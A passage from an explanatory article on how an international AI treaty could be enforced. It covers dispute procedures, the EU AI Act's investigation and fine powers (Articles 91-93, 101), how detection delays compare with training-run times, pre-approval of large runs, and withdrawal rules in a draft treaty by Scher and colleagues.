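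The weakness is that A can keep training while B works its way up the list. The article makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and a government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence will probably think the exception applies. The state that acts must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its data centres.

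Even a clear ruling doesn't guarantee that the loser complies. In 1949, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain, but Albania did not pay for more than 40 years.

### The European Union's powers over AI companies

The European Union's AI Act contains a procedure of this kind that is already law, though it applies to companies. The European Commission can use it to check providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots:

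1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and answers by a deadline.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the model may pose a large-scale risk, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the company to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
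4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can hold talks with the company during the process. If the company promises corrective measures in those talks, the Commission can make the promises legally binding.

Two features would suit a treaty. A company that withholds information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, so it can't reliably save money by refusing. The Commission can also fine companies for negligent breaches, not just intentional ones, so a company whose agents broke the rules couldn't escape a fine just by showing that nobody had told them to.

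The Commission investigates, decides and punishes, which would alarm a state in A's position. As safeguards, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. States rarely accept a court with that much power over them. The Commission can also shut a company out of a large market, but no agency can do the same to the United States or China.

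These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience with them. By December the Commission did not appear to have announced an evaluation or a fine under these articles, but it may have sent requests for information without publicising them. The rules mainly concern models that companies offer in the EU, so they might not cover a model that a developer trained in secret and kept to itself.

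### When the finding comes too late

A correct finding may arrive after A has finished the prohibited model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. If A's 20,000 chips were H100s working at 40% of their top speed, they would reach that limit in about 35 hours. Even if B had sent its first request for an explanation the moment training began, A would have more than three days left to answer.

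With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days. Under the example standards described earlier, B could take up to 14 days to detect it, and the disclosure procedure could last another 31. If both took that long, the finding would come 16 days after A crossed the limit, and no one would yet have voted on a penalty.

The largest training runs take months, which leaves more time, but that time could shrink quickly. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 30 days on the same chips after one year and 10 days after two. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as training.

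Once the model exists and A can hide copies of it, B has worse options. Scher and colleagues point out that if a trained model is dangerous to use, the treaty must also control inference, which would require more intrusive checks. The council could make A give up chips, which would limit how widely A could use the model and slow the training of the next one. It could also release B from the same limit to restore the balance, but this would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

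Treaties can reduce the delay by requiring permission before training starts. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Running without approval would itself be the violation, so B would not have to prove what the run was for. A precautionary pause could then stop the run while the investigation continued. The draft also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, so B would have far longer to find them.

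None of this would stop a state that decided to break the treaty openly. *Article XV* of the draft on the book's website requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must help inspectors confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. A state that ignored this rule could finish a training run long before the year was over. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips under monitoring so that people could keep using existing AI, and accepted that other states would have less time to react.
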